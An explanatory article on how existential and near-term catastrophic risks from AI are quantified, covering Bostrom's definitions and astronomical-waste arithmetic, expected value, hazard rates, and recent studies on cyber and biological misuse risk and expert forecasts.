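# How existential risk from artificial intelligence is calculated: probabilities, expected values and decisions

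## Existential risk, probability and expected value

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, but much of the current discussion concerns artificial intelligence, and in particular superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Philosophers, economists and forecasters still make calculations about these risks, mostly with simple tools. They start from a definition, use a kind of probability that does not require repeated events, do some multiplication, and choose whose interests to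 count.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in 2002 and wrote much of the work that others now argue with. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on existential risk, AI safety and the long-term future. The institute began as a three-year project but ran for nineteen years, closing on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his websites.

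### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk along three dimensions: scope (how many people it threatens), intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and probability. Car theft is personal in scope, a recession in one country is local and the thinning of the ozone layer is global, but all three are endurable in intensity. A fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

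The definition of existential risk excludes even some global catastrophes, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it might destroy the cities under attack.

Most later writers use the version in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which renamed intensity "severity" and extended scope to include future generations as well as living people. It also redefined an existential risk as one that threatens *premature* extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the potential for *desirable* development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out at some time, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction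 as such cannot be the catastrophe. It is also not necessarily a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or leaves Earth for good, so long as intelligent and sentient successors go on living well.

Bostrom's four 2013 classes of existential risk are based on technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. They correspond roughly to four classes with more colourful names in his 2002 paper.

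| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest class of 2002 | An example from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | Bang | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild, because the easily reached coal and oil are gone |
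| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can repair | Shriek | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own narrow values |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Whimper | Competition slowly favours beings that spend nothing on the things people value |

AI became the central case partly because it could bring about more than one of these outcomes. In 2002, Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" only fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. He also listed a superintelligence with faulty goals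 among the shrieks. But he wanted superintelligence to be developed early, because it could help humanity manage the other dangers on the list. This double role makes the risk from AI much harder to calculate than the risk from an asteroid, which has no such benefit. Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought the subject to a wide public.

Current surveys keep the broad definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks from AI. They stress that people cannot learn from any of these mistakes and build better safeguards afterwards, which rules out trial and error, the ordinary way of making a technology safe.

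### Credence and frequency

Probability can mean a measured frequency. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 for the coming century. That is the chance of an impact; extinction would probably take a larger body, three to ten kilometres across. Most existential risks have no such figure, so a probability for them is a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1 based on whatever evidence a person has.

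Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the example of a person standing in front of a cave who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe in the sense that matters for the decision, and the person is right to stay out if the expected harm of going in is greater than the expected benefit. This reasoning does not require a long series of similar caves. The "true" chance of a lion is either 0 or 1, which does not help someone who does not know which it is.

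Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some probability of disaster.

One weakness of credences is that informed people can hold very different ones. Bostrom repeats two examples from the Cold War. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to shape American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that the war would happen and kill everyone. In other fields, markets can discourage bad credences because people who bet on them lose money. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody could collect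 on a bet that it will happen. In 2002, Bostrom himself put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but he didn't base the figure on a calculation or give a time frame.

Some credences are still better than others. They have to obey the rules of probability and change when evidence arrives. One way to organize them is what Bostrom calls the direct method, which involves listing the ways things could go wrong, giving each a probability, and subtracting the sum from one to get the chance of success. Strictly, the subtraction is right only if no two of the disasters can both occur. The result also depends on how complete the list is, so Bostrom added "something unforeseen" to each of his classes.

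### Expected value

To get from a probability to a decision, most of the literature uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a dam with a 1% chance of failing this year, and suppose that a failure would kill 1,000 people:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 expected deaths.

The figure of ten deaths is an average over a great many dams of this kind. At any one dam, either nobody dies or 1,000 people do, so the figure does not predict the outcome there. It is useful because it puts different kinds of risk on one scale. A repair that cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5% prevents five expected deaths, as many as a measure that is certain to save five people, and by this standard the two deserve equal effort.

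With many dams, a government that follows the rule will lose fewer lives over the years than one that does not. Humanity has only one future, so this justification does not apply to existential risk, and anyone who uses the rule there has to defend it in some other way. The size of the stakes also dominates the calculation. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths. If later generations count as well, the expected loss is far greater. Bostrom's lowest figure for the lives the future could hold is 10^16, more than a million times the present population, so even a tiny probability of losing them gives an enormous expected loss.

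Greaves also uses expected value to repair the definition of existential catastrophe. If the definition refers to the value that an event actually destroys, people living under a seemingly permanent dictatorship, built with the help of AI, cannot know whether an existential catastrophe has happened, because the regime might yet fall. Helping a pedestrian across the road could also count as an existential catastrophe, because it changes, through a series of small effects, which people are later born, and one of them might set up that dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it more natural to ask how far an event lowers the *expected* value of the future, given the evidence, and by that measure helping the pedestrian is not a catastrophe. She acknowledges that her arguments are not watertight, but most calculations in this field fit her version better because they use expected values throughout.

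### Hazard rate

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period of time. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

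1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Adding the yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe can happen only once. Over a thousand years the chance is about 63%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares this to a patient with severe heart disease, who will very probably survive any given day but whose small daily risks add up until they dominate the outlook.

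Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, written for the British government, used the rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that humanity will not be there to enjoy future benefits. That rate seems modest over a century, but over 10,000 years, about as long as farming has existed, it leaves humanity a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of survival.

That result depends on the assumption that the rate stays constant. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century. If every later century also carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5%. If the risk instead halves each century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 81%. Evidence about the present century cannot distinguish these cases, but the expected length of the future is finite in the first and, if nothing else ends it,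 infinite in the second.

### Whose interests count

The British philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known question about the badness of extinction near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the second and third is very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so if the last 1% also died, almost all of human history might never happen.

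With today's population, the first step means about 7.9 billion deaths and the second about 80 million more. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, the first step is therefore about 99 times as bad as the second. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, so it adds the loss of all later generations to the second step. Parfit's answer also assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they never could, the war that kills 99% would itself be an existential catastrophe, of the stagnation kind, and the difference between the second and third outcomes would be smaller.

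The impersonal view follows easily from the theory that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Its critics answer that a person who never comes into existence cannot lose anything. But any large policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so almost everyone in the distant future will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives little reason to object to a policy that leaves those people miserable. The badness of extinction is also disputed on other grounds. Greaves notes that people who give very strong priority to preventing suffering may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, but that even they are likely to regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

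Bostrom's earlier work mostly took the impersonal view, but in his 2026 paper he takes a person-affecting view, weighing only the interests of people alive today, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this focus very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom had, however, raised the same concern in 2002, when he observed that if a desirable future has to include the people now living, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential disaster, since almost all of them would be dead. He left open whether a desirable future does have to include them. Under an impersonal view, little is lost by a delay that makes AI safer, while under a person-affecting view each year of delay means losing tens of millions of lives that a successful superintelligence might have saved.

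### How likely, how bad, what to do

Disputes about existential risk often conflate several questions, including how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Estimates of the likelihood depend on evidence about technology and human behaviour, and published estimates for AI differ widely. The severity depends partly on ethics and partly on how long humanity would otherwise last. Two people who agree on a 5% risk can differ a million-fold about the expected loss if only one of them counts future generations.

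The decision also depends on how much an action would change the probability. Bostrom gives the example of a wave of destruction already spreading through space at the speed of light from an accident in a distant galaxy. It would be as bad as anything on his list, but it calls for no policy because nobody could see it coming or stop it. Conversely, a programme that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% prevents eight million expected deaths among people now alive. Whether it is worthwhile depends on its cost and on what else the money could do. Reducing the risk from AI may also mean giving up some of the technology's benefits, so the probability of catastrophe, whether high or low, does not settle the decision by itself.

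## A near-term estimate: AI catastrophes within five years

Most professional risk estimates concern events that happen often and soon. A motor insurer in a large country handles thousands of claims a week, sets next year's premiums from them, and finds out within a year or so whether it charged enough. Its forecasts have five useful features:

1. A base rate. Comparable events have happened before, so the insurer can count how often.
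2. A resolution date. On a known day, everyone can check whether the forecast came true.
3. Feedback. The insurer makes many forecasts, sees which ones were wrong and corrects its method.
4. A bounded loss. Even a terrible year costs a sum that somebody can estimate and pay.
5. Survivors. People remain who can investigate what happened and do better next time.

A forecast of human extinction by a given year has little in common with the insurer's case beyond a resolution date. The harm that people might do with AI over the next five years falls between the two. Cyberattacks for ransom are fairly close to the insurer's case, while an epidemic started with an engineered virus is much further from it.

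### Attempts, success and damage

Analysts usually split a risk of this kind into factors and multiply them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes three factors from older safety-critical industries: how often someone starts a dangerous chain of events, the chance that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. Putting numbers on a risk lets a regulator set a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. If an analyst predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime damage by ten, the next few years' losses can show that the prediction was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to refute.

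Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. For a world in which the gangs get no useful help from AI, the most likely values are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds technically and a 30% chance that the victim then pays. The gangs hope for about $100,000 each time. Purely as an illustration, these figures give

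10 × 200 × 0.10 × 0.30 × $100,000 = $6 million a year.

This estimate covers only ransoms, not repairs or lost business. Now suppose, again for illustration, that AI lets each gang make 300 attempts instead of 200 and raises the technical success rate to 15%. Together, these modest changes multiply the expected loss by 2.25, to $13.5 million. If AI also doubled the number of gangs by making the work easier for less skilled criminals, the expected loss would reach $27 million.

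Errors in the factors also multiply. Murray and colleagues think there could plausibly be between 1 and 40 gangs of this type, and that each could make 75 to 500 attempts a year. With the other factors fixed, the annual loss is then between $225,000 and $60 million. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the team used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and records the spread of the results.

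The 10% chance of success combines probability estimates for nine steps. A gang has to break in (60%), get its code to run (50%), gain administrator rights (70%) and complete six further steps, and each percentage assumes that the gang has completed the step before. Multiplying the most likely value for each step gives about 6%, so the round figure of 10% is somewhat high.

### What can be measured

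There are records for some of these inputs. For example, security firms survey victims about whether they paid and how much. Failed attacks are harder to count, because criminals do not advertise them and victims often never notice. Murray and colleagues therefore estimated the number of attempts indirectly, in three ways. They got 150 a year from the working hours of a ten-person gang, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay motivated, and they settled on 200. The two higher figures assume a 10% success rate, so an error in that rate would distort them too. Published counts do not help much. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 160,000 for every criminal in the business, but it probably counted every scan or fraudulent email as an attempt.

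The effect of AI is even harder to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the ransomware factors would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve particular test problems. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. With a language model's estimates in place of the experts', the predicted increases in total loss were much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

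Security companies such as VulnCheck regularly count the software flaws that attackers use. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). So far, attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. Compared with the previous half-year, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. Flaws found with the help of AI did not turn out to be unusually dangerous, as attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

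The 1.4% compares two different groups, since many of the 495 flaws were published earlier, and attackers may take months or years to exploit the new ones. It is therefore not the chance that attackers will ever exploit a given flaw. VulnCheck (2026) also found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published that year. Neither percentage measures damage, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than a hundred in obscure ones. Still, a forecaster who gets this number wrong will find out within six months, which is unusually soon for a risk connected with AI.

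Biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly anything to count. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose. If no attack of a certain kind has happened for 30 years, an annual risk of 10% is hard to believe, because the chance of such a record would be only about 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, the chance would be about 55%, so the record could not rule that risk out. A record from before capable AI existed also provides little evidence of how AI changes the risk.

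### One link in the chain

Researchers can still measure parts of the chain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

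Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures before giving up or running out of time. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

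If AI changed only the chance of making the virus, multiplying it by the estimated 1.4, the expected harm from such attacks would rise by 40%, with a range from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than 160%. But AI could also change how many people try. The trial was not designed to measure that, and it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since the summer of 2025.

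The trial also tested forecasters. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their predictions were too high by a factor of nearly two for the internet group and about five for the AI group. They can now use the result to adjust their forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament raises the separate question of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts about the rest of the century.

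### Pricing events that have not happened

Counts and trials help with dangers that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more worried about dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They propose writing detailed stories about AI catastrophes and having insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how often such events would happen and what they would cost.

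American terrorism insurance provides a precedent, because a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers in the area. They mainly estimate the size of the loss, but Carpenter and colleagues also want a frequency, which is probably harder to estimate.

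In Carpenter and colleagues' procedure, one team writes a scenario, such as a terrorist who uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates the scenario's frequency and cost, and also revises its estimates for real events as they happen. The first team combines the figures, publishes them with the scenario and then writes another. The two groups are meant to stay independent, which is sensible because people who write a frightening scenario may misjudge how likely it is.

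The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson process, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, and each causes a random loss *Z*. If *N*(*t*) of them happen in *t* years, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*₍*N*(*t*)₎,

and the expected loss per year is *λ* times the average size of a loss. For illustration, a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $50 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. One that happens once in 200 years and costs $400 billion adds another $2 billion. The rarer event accounts for two-thirds of the total, and an analyst who looks only at the past few decades may well leave it out.

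Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst underestimates expected losses by not speculating. If she would have thought of a scenario anyway with probability *π*, her estimate is too low on average by (1 − *π*) times the expected loss from that scenario. In the example, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, so with *π* at 25% her estimate is too low by an average of $1.5 billion a year.

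This takes the underwriters' figures as the standard, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check" on them. They allow for errors in the estimated losses, but treat them as random noise that averages out to zero. That assumption looks optimistic, because the forecasts in the biology trial were too high on average for both groups. If underwriters share a similar misconception, writing more scenarios will not remove it. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, which is true for a bomb in Atlanta but might not be if the loss included every future generation.

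### Asking 272 experts

The broadest recent estimate of near-term AI catastrophes comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, so 34 to 163 people assessed each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

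The panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are. When the experts instead assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table gives the averages for four of the risks that the panel thought most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
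|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are high, but the definition covers very different events. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, which is far from extinction. The financial threshold could be met without any deaths, for example by $100 billion in fraud losses. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already caused larger losses each year. The definition has no upper limit, and it also includes a permanent authoritarian takeover, which could be an existential catastrophe. Nearly every qualifying event would leave billions of survivors who could learn from it, though people living under a permanent dictatorship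 might not be free to use what they had learned.

The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Some of the risks also had no base rate to start from. The questions are due to be resolved in the autumn of 2030. Officials can count deaths, but it is much less clear who would decide whether AI had concentrated power badly enough to qualify, or how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

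Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that it is high. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks overlap (a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), and one event could set off several. If they all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely single risk.

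The combined probability also determines how much anyone can learn in 2030 from five years without a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the panel's figures imply at most a 15% chance of that outcome, so it would be fairly strong evidence that the experts had been too pessimistic. If the risks are closely linked, the chance could be nearly 80%, and the same outcome would be very weak evidence of excessive pessimism.

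## Bostrom's calculation of what extinction would cost

The experts in the Delphi study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but they did not have to judge how much worse a larger disaster would be. Nick Bostrom tried to calculate this for human extinction. He estimates how many people could live in the future if humanity did not go extinct, and counts their lives as part of the loss. The hard part is estimating the numbers he multiplies, which come from astronomy, computer science and ethics.

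### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) first considers delay in settling other star systems, rather than extinction. Stars emit energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Each year of delay therefore causes a loss, which Bostrom measured in lives that never begin.

He confined the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it holds about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support

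10^10 × 10^13 = 10^23 people at a time.

If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^23 lives, or about 3 × 10^13 lives per second.

The figure is much larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom used estimates that the energy of one star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could then power 10^25 minds, and the supercluster could power 10^38. A century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 3 × 10^28 per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

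Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up space settlement. By these figures, settling space even one second sooner would do more good than any charity has ever done. But a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

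He did not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for just one billion years, or ten million centuries, then at 10^38 lives per century the whole future holds 10^45 lives. One percent of that is 10^43 lives, as many as humanity would lose in a delay of 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years.

The number of lives per century cancels out, so the result does not depend on whether the people are biological or run on computers. More exactly, let *P* be the probability of success, *T* the usable lifetime of the cosmos and *d* the delay. The expected length of the settled future is *P* × (*T* − *d*). Raising *P* by 0.01 makes up for a delay of

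*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*P* + 0.01).

When *T* is one billion years, the answer is 10 million years if success is otherwise 99% likely, and nearly 20 million if it is otherwise 50% likely. When *T* is five billion years, both answers are five times as large. Bostrom's figure is therefore correct and rather cautious.

The formula leaves out any danger during the wait, so its result shouldn't be read as the length of a pause that humanity should accept. At the Stern review's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. This doesn't undermine Bostrom's comparison, because the danger of waiting is itself an existential risk and should be counted as one. But a proposal to slow a technology down has to reduce risk by more than the waiting adds, and over a few decades the delay could raise or lower the total risk.

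Discounting has the same mathematical effect. If a benefit counts for 1% less with each year of delay, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of only one or two years. Bostrom says that his argument could accommodate some discounting. His claim that the waste is enormous does allow for it, since a loss of 10^29 lives per second would still be enormous after a large reduction. But the figure of 10 million years holds only if the discount rate is almost exactly zero.

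Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 would live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without outweighing everything else. But if there is even a 1% chance that some of them will survive to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps because medicine becomes able to halt ageing, those alive have an enormous amount to gain, and they might die of old age if progress is too slow. Someone with this view would therefore have to balance speed against safety, an idea that Bostrom developed into a full model in 2026.

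### How many lives the future could hold

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom turned from the cost of each second to the total. He gave three estimates, the smallest of which ignores space altogether. Following Parfit, he assumed that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he added that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably:

10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of life.

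At roughly 100 years per life, that is 10^16 lives. The population figure is modest, about an eighth of the number of people alive today, but the time span is a much stronger assumption, since it is several thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

| Who is counted | Main assumptions | Years of life | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | A billion people for a billion years | 10^18 | 10^16 |
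| Biological people throughout the reachable universe | One star in 1,000 has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Minds that run on computers | Each star powers 10^42 operations per second for 5 billion years, and a mind needs 10^17 | 10^54 | 10^52 |

The second estimate depends on how far humanity could travel. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some galaxies are out of reach even for a spacecraft moving at nearly the speed of light. Bostrom put the limit at 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. At the density he gives, a sphere of that radius contains about 3 × 10^21 solar masses of ordinary matter. He used a "luminosity ratio" of 100, which seems to mean one star for every hundred solar masses of matter. That leaves 3 × 10^19 stars and, at one in 1,000, 3 × 10^16 habitable planets. If each provides 10^18 years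 of life, like Earth in the first estimate, the total is 3 × 10^34 years of life. Bostrom calls the last few inputs debatable, but notes that the answer would still be astronomical if they were wrong by a few factors of ten.

The third estimate replaces planets with computers. It assumes that people will learn to build emulations, which are computer programs that reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to have its experiences. As in 2003, each star could run 10^25 such minds. If the average star lasts five billion years and no new ones form, 3 × 10^19 stars give about 1.5 × 10^54 years of experience. (Bostrom equates this with 10^71 computer operations, but he seems to have left out the number of seconds in a year. His inputs give about 10^78. The estimate of life-years is unaffected.)

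This estimate also requires emulations to be conscious. Bostrom doesn't assume that every kind of machine would be. One of his examples of existential catastrophe is a future in which machines without consciousness replace people. Such a civilisation could use all the energy of the stars and still contain nobody who benefits. The same technology could therefore give the largest figure in the table or zero, depending on whether emulations are conscious, which is still an unsolved question.

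According to Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives at least 10^35 future lives, or 10^58 with digital people. Those are about a thousand times and a million times the corresponding figures from a year earlier, respectively. Newberry adds that nobody had seriously tried to estimate the *expected* number of future lives. Bostrom's figures describe how many lives physics and technology would allow. To get an expected number, he would have to multiply each figure by the chance that humanity lasts that long and chooses to live that way.

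Bostrom treats the smallest figure as a minimum for the expected loss because it leaves out space settlement and minds run on computers. But if a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now had only a one in 1,000 chance of lasting the full billion years, and otherwise died out early, the expected loss would be nearer 10^13 lives. Bostrom thinks the danger may become extremely low once humanity reaches technological maturity. The philosopher David Thorstad later assumed instead that there is a risk in every century.

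### Multiplying by a very small number

The next step is to multiply the lives at stake by a change in risk. Bostrom first considers a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10^-2, so a millionth of it is 10^-8, and

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

By this calculation, a project that lowers the risk of extinction from, say, 5% to 4.999999% does as much good as one that is certain to save a hundred million people. This matches the paper's figure of a hundred times a million lives.

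Bostrom then repeats the exercise with the largest estimate. To allow for doubt, he gives the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He also shrinks the reduction in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20. The product is

10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

The paper describes the result as worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". A hundred billion (10^11) times a billion (10^9) is 10^20 lives, but the correct result is 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. The correct wording would be "a thousand billion billion times as much as a billion human lives".

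The slip understates the result, so correcting it strengthens Bostrom's case on its own terms. His conclusion needs only a number far larger than the benefit of any ordinary good deed, and 10^20 is already large enough. The argument therefore holds even if the estimate of future lives contains very large errors. But readers can't rely on everyday experience to notice when a number of this size is badly wrong, so they have to check each step.

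The change in risk is harder to defend than the number of lives. Bostrom points out that when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a hidden flaw in their analysis may be much greater than the chance they calculated. Likewise, nobody could show that a real project lowers existential risk by 10^-20 rather than raising it by that amount or more. Bostrom mentions extremely small chances in a note as an unresolved problem for theories of this kind, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone should act on them. Most practical proposals don't need such small numbers, however. A programme that could credibly cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth 10^12 lives on the smallest estimate.

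### Maxipok

From these calculations, Bostrom derived a rule of thumb that he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The derivation is short. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing by comparison, the expected value of the future is

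*P* × *K*.

If nothing people do now makes much difference to *K*, the best action is the one with the highest *P*.

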